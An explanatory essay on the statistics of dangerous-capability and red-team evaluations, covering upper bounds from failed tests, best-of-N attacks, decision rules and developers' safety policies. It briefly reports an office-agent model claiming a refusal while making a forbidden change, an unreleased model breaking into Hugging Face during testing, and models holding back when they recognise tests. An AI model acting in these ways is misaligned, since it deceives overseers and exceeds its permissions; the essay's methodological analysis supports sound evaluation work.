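A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets one at the point where a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The evidence that a model is below a threshold usually consists of failed tests. Its strength depends on how likely a model above the threshold would be to fail the same tests.

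### No successes on twenty items

If a model solves a share p of all items of some kind, it fails n randomly drawn ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 20 items, the 95% upper bound on its solve rate is 13.9%. A model with that solve rate would fail all 20 about one time in twenty, so 20 failures can't rule out lower rates at the usual standard. With more items, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of items. This is called the rule of three.

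| Items, all failed once | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a model fails all ten attempts at each of ten items, what the 100 failures rule out depends on how much the model's success rate varies between items.

| The model's success rate | Highest average rate still open at 95% |
|---|---|
| The same on every item | 3% |
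| Spread in the U-shape that Wang found on most benchmarks | 10% |
| 100% on some items and zero on the rest | 26% |

In the last row the reruns add nothing, so the bound is the same as for ten items run once, and the model could still solve up to 26% of such items. That figure assumes that ten runs would reveal any item the model can solve. But if the model solves an item on only 5% of runs, it will fail all ten runs 60% of the time. Allowing for this, the model could solve up to nearly two thirds of such items at that rate.

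The grader must also be able to recognize a success. In Khurdi's tests of office agents, one model family made a forbidden change while stating that it had refused. A grader reading only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, but comparing the database before and after the run revealed the change.

### How much evidence a clean result carries

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses. Under the first, a model gives harmful answers at a rate p, and under the second at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

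Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Kaur expresses the evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of one hypothesis. The table gives results for 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests.

| Higher harm rate, p | Evidence from a clean result | Evidence from one harmful answer | Chance of a clean result at rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits | 2.77 bits | 0.5% |
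| 0.5% | 1.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits | 0.63 bits | 59% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits | 0.96 bits | 95% |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits | 1.00 bits | 99.5% |

A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14 when p is 1%, but by less than 1.03 when p is 0.01%. It can therefore be good evidence about common failures, but it provides almost no evidence about rare ones.

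Kaur emphasizes that a clean result carries more weight than a single harmful answer in the first two rows, but both results favour the lower rate there. At a rate of 1%, a tester should expect about five harmful answers in 520, so finding only one favours the lower rate. In the last three rows, a single harmful answer favours the higher rate.

To have less than a 5% chance of missing a harm, a tester needs 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is 0.1% and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

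The same arithmetic applies to successes on dangerous tasks, where tests are often much smaller. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the odds that its true success rate is 5% rather than 10% rise by a factor of only about three.

All these figures assume that the trials are approximately independent, but test builders often write many prompts from one template. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

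Readers can't always make this correction from published results. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so a prompt with one bad response out of five counts the same as one with five. Readers therefore can't work out how often a user would get a harmful response.

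A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Kaur found that the prompts in two safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to real users' requests, on two measures of text similarity. But those requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### Average performance and best performance

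A universe score averages over all acceptable wordings. This suits a claim about a product whose customers each phrase a request in their own way and try it once. The average may be the wrong quantity to estimate for a dangerous capability, because someone trying to cause harm can retry, rephrase and keep the best result.

Cronbach, one of the founders of generalizability theory, distinguished tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires, from tests of maximum performance, such as ability tests. Misuse by a persistent person is closer to the second case, so a claim that a model lacks a capability concerns its maximum performance.

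A model's chance of succeeding at least once in many runs can be much higher than its chance of succeeding in a single run. If it has a 5% chance of success per run on one item, it will succeed at least once in 20 independent runs 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. If 5% is instead an average over many items, the result depends on how the successes are distributed across them.

| How an average success rate of 5% arises | Share of items solved at least once in 20 runs |
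|---|---|
| 5% on every item | 64% |
| The U-shaped spread | 17% |
| 100% on one item in twenty, zero on the rest | 5% |

All three models would get the same benchmark score, so a tester needs repeated runs to tell them apart. Repeated runs add little precision to an average but are essential for estimating a maximum.

Failed runs are weaker evidence about whether a model can succeed at least once in many attempts than about its success rate on a single run. After 20 failed runs at one task, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 14% per run. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the tester would need about 1,170 failures in a row. At these levels of risk and confidence, the tester needs about 58 failed runs for each attempt the attacker will make.

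Rephrasing a prompt can matter more than rerunning it. Suppose a model succeeds half the time with one of ten wordings and never with the other nine. A tester who picks one wording at random has at least a 90% chance of seeing only failures, however many times they run it. An attacker who tries each wording twice has a 75% chance of success. Variation between wordings can be averaged out when estimating typical performance, but when testing whether a model lacks a capability, it shows how much someone could gain by searching for a wording that works.

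The best wording in a test can score well by luck. For the invented debugging model, success rates vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 60%. If the rates follow a bell-shaped distribution, the best of 20 wordings would have a true rate of about 79%. But if wording made no difference and the tester made 20 independent runs with each, the highest-scoring wording would still score about 80% by chance. The tester therefore has to try that wording again on new items. METR similarly chooses a harness on a small development set before the main test.

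A maximum also needs a limit on attempts, because with unlimited attempts any success rate above zero eventually produces a success. A useful claim states how many attempts the attacker can make, and with what skills and tools. It also matters whether the attacker can recognize a success. Someone attacking a server usually knows when they have got in, but a novice with 20 different laboratory protocols may not be able to tell which one works.

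### Three decision rules

Suppose a policy sets a threshold at a success rate of 20% on a certain kind of hacking task. The developer could use any of these rules:

- **Point estimate:** add safeguards if the observed rate is 20% or more.
- **Upper bound:** add safeguards unless the 95% upper bound is below 20%.
- **Upper bound with a margin:** add safeguards unless the 95% upper bound is below 10%.

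The table shows how often a developer following each rule would clear a model, which means adding no safeguards. It assumes that the items are independent and that each is run once.

| True success rate | Point estimate, 20 items | Upper bound, 20 items | Point estimate, 100 items | Upper bound, 100 items | Bound with margin, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 36% | almost always | almost always | 44% |
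| 15% | 65% | 4% | 89% | 35% | almost never |
| 25% | 23% | 0.3% | 10% | 0.3% | almost never |

Using the point estimate risks clearing a dangerous model. With 20 items, it means clearing a model with a true rate of 25% almost a quarter of the time. Using the upper bound rarely leads to that mistake, but with 20 items it means imposing safeguards on a model with a true rate of 5% nearly two times in three. Testing 100 items almost eliminates those false alarms, so the upper-bound rule gives developers a reason to run larger tests.

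A policy that required proof of danger before acting would instead let a developer avoid safeguards by testing less. With 20 items, the 95% lower bound exceeds the 20% threshold only if the model succeeds on at least eight. A model with a true success rate of 25% would do that just 10% of the time.

The margin produces the most false alarms. With 20 items it never clears a model, because even a model that fails all 20 has an upper bound of 14%. But it allows for things that the interval leaves out, such as a better prompt or harness discovered after release. Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be, because the test contains no data on future methods.

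The choice between the rules depends on how bad each error is. Kaur derives the amount of evidence needed from the prior odds that the model is dangerous and how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If release would be 100 times as bad and the prior odds are even, a clean result has to lower the odds of danger by a factor of 100. With the same pair of hypotheses as before, this takes 915 prompts when the higher harm rate is 1% and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

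OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives an idea of what can result from overestimating or underestimating a model's capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring of the company's most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need, and that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training. If such precautions turn out to be unnecessary, that computing and time are wasted. Earlier, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

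### How developers' policies treat uncertainty

OpenAI's framework aims to measure maximum performance, so its testers are supposed to use the highest-capability settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even so, OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better methods. Anthropic has not always tested for maximum performance. In a 2024 entry in its policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as best-of-N (making several attempts and keeping the best).

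The first stage of OpenAI's process resembles the point-estimate rule. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", and if a model stays below all of them, the company's safety advisers may conclude that it lacks the capability. They also weigh other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The framework's section on measurement does not specify a confidence level or a minimum number of items. If a model recognizes tests and holds back on them, every run is biased in the same direction, and repeating the tests does not remove the bias. The framework therefore calls for either a method that overcomes this problem or "a conservative upper bound" on the model's true performance.

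OpenAI has also acted on something like an upper bound. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model in development. It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The precaution was justified here, but one case can't show how often such a rule would raise a false alarm.

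The rule may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but according to Constantin, the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to include a margin below its capability thresholds. Under the May 2025 version, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from those thresholds. An earlier version had mentioned a numerical margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. The company found that it couldn't confidently predict how much a model would improve over that range, and used rough predictions instead.

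Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes most of its thresholds in words and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It doesn't say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its recommendations set no confidence level. This leaves room for evidence that doesn't fit a formula, but it also makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment.

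Anthropic changed its approach partly because its test results were no longer clear. Its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model is close to a threshold but may not have crossed it (Anthropic, 2026). The company has applied the safeguards to such models as a precaution.

A small test is enough to produce a zone of this kind. With a threshold of 20% and 20 items, the 95% interval includes the threshold for any result from one to seven successes. With 100 items, the unclear results run from 14 to 27 successes, a much smaller share of the possible scores. But Anthropic's problem in biology goes beyond sample size. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, and passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high.

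### Hard tasks and expert judgement

Evaluators can reply that a few hard, realistic tasks may be more informative than hundreds of easy questions. An evaluator learns more from a model's failure to break into a realistic network than from its wrong answer to a quiz question about networks. The invented figures below compare a model above a threshold with one below it.

| Task | Model above the threshold succeeds | Model below it succeeds | A failure favours "below" by | A success favours "above" by |
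|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 95% | 90% | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| Realistic task | 80% | 10% | 4.5 | 8 |
| Extremely hard task | 5% | 0.05% | 1.05 | 100 |

Three independent failures on realistic tasks would favour "below" by a factor of about 90, so in this example the evaluators are right. Kaur makes a similar point about skilled attempts to get harmful answers from a model. If such an attempt works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt gives as much evidence of safety as getting no harmful answers to about 4,400 passive prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The attempt counts as one trial even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to the earlier ones.

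Wang explains why making tasks even harder doesn't compensate for having few of them. Solving an important open problem is convincing even with a sample of one, but failing to solve it provides almost no information, because everyone expected a failure. The last row of the table shows the same thing. Extremely hard tasks can reveal a dangerous capability, but they are nearly useless for showing that a model lacks one. To show that, a developer needs tasks that a dangerous model would usually solve.

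The developer has to know that the realistic task's figure of 80% is right before using it. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the capability. A control can also detect a broken harness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault in the harness makes every task impossible. Three failures then favour "below" by a factor of about 7 instead of 90, because the fault would cause all three whether or not the model had the capability. If the control model succeeds in the same harness, that rules out such a fault, which running more tasks on the original model can't do if it keeps failing.

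Evaluators also point out that developers don't decide on test scores alone. OpenAI based its August decision about Astra on both evaluations and expert assessments, and its framework allows for laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model. An expert can see whether a model failed at the last step or never understood the task, even when a grader records both as zero. Wang makes a related point about human interviews, where the interviewer learns from how the candidate solves a problem. Wang argues that if tests keep getting smaller and harder, they will probably have to produce more information per question.

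Expert judgement is also uncertain, however. Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It committed to publishing a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, rather than relying on those assessments alone. Longer studies don't always resolve the uncertainty. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

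In generalizability theory, experts count as graders, so a developer can measure how much they disagree. Several experts could read the same transcripts and each write down a probability that the model is above the threshold before discussing it. The spread of their answers would show how much the decision depended on which expert the developer asked.
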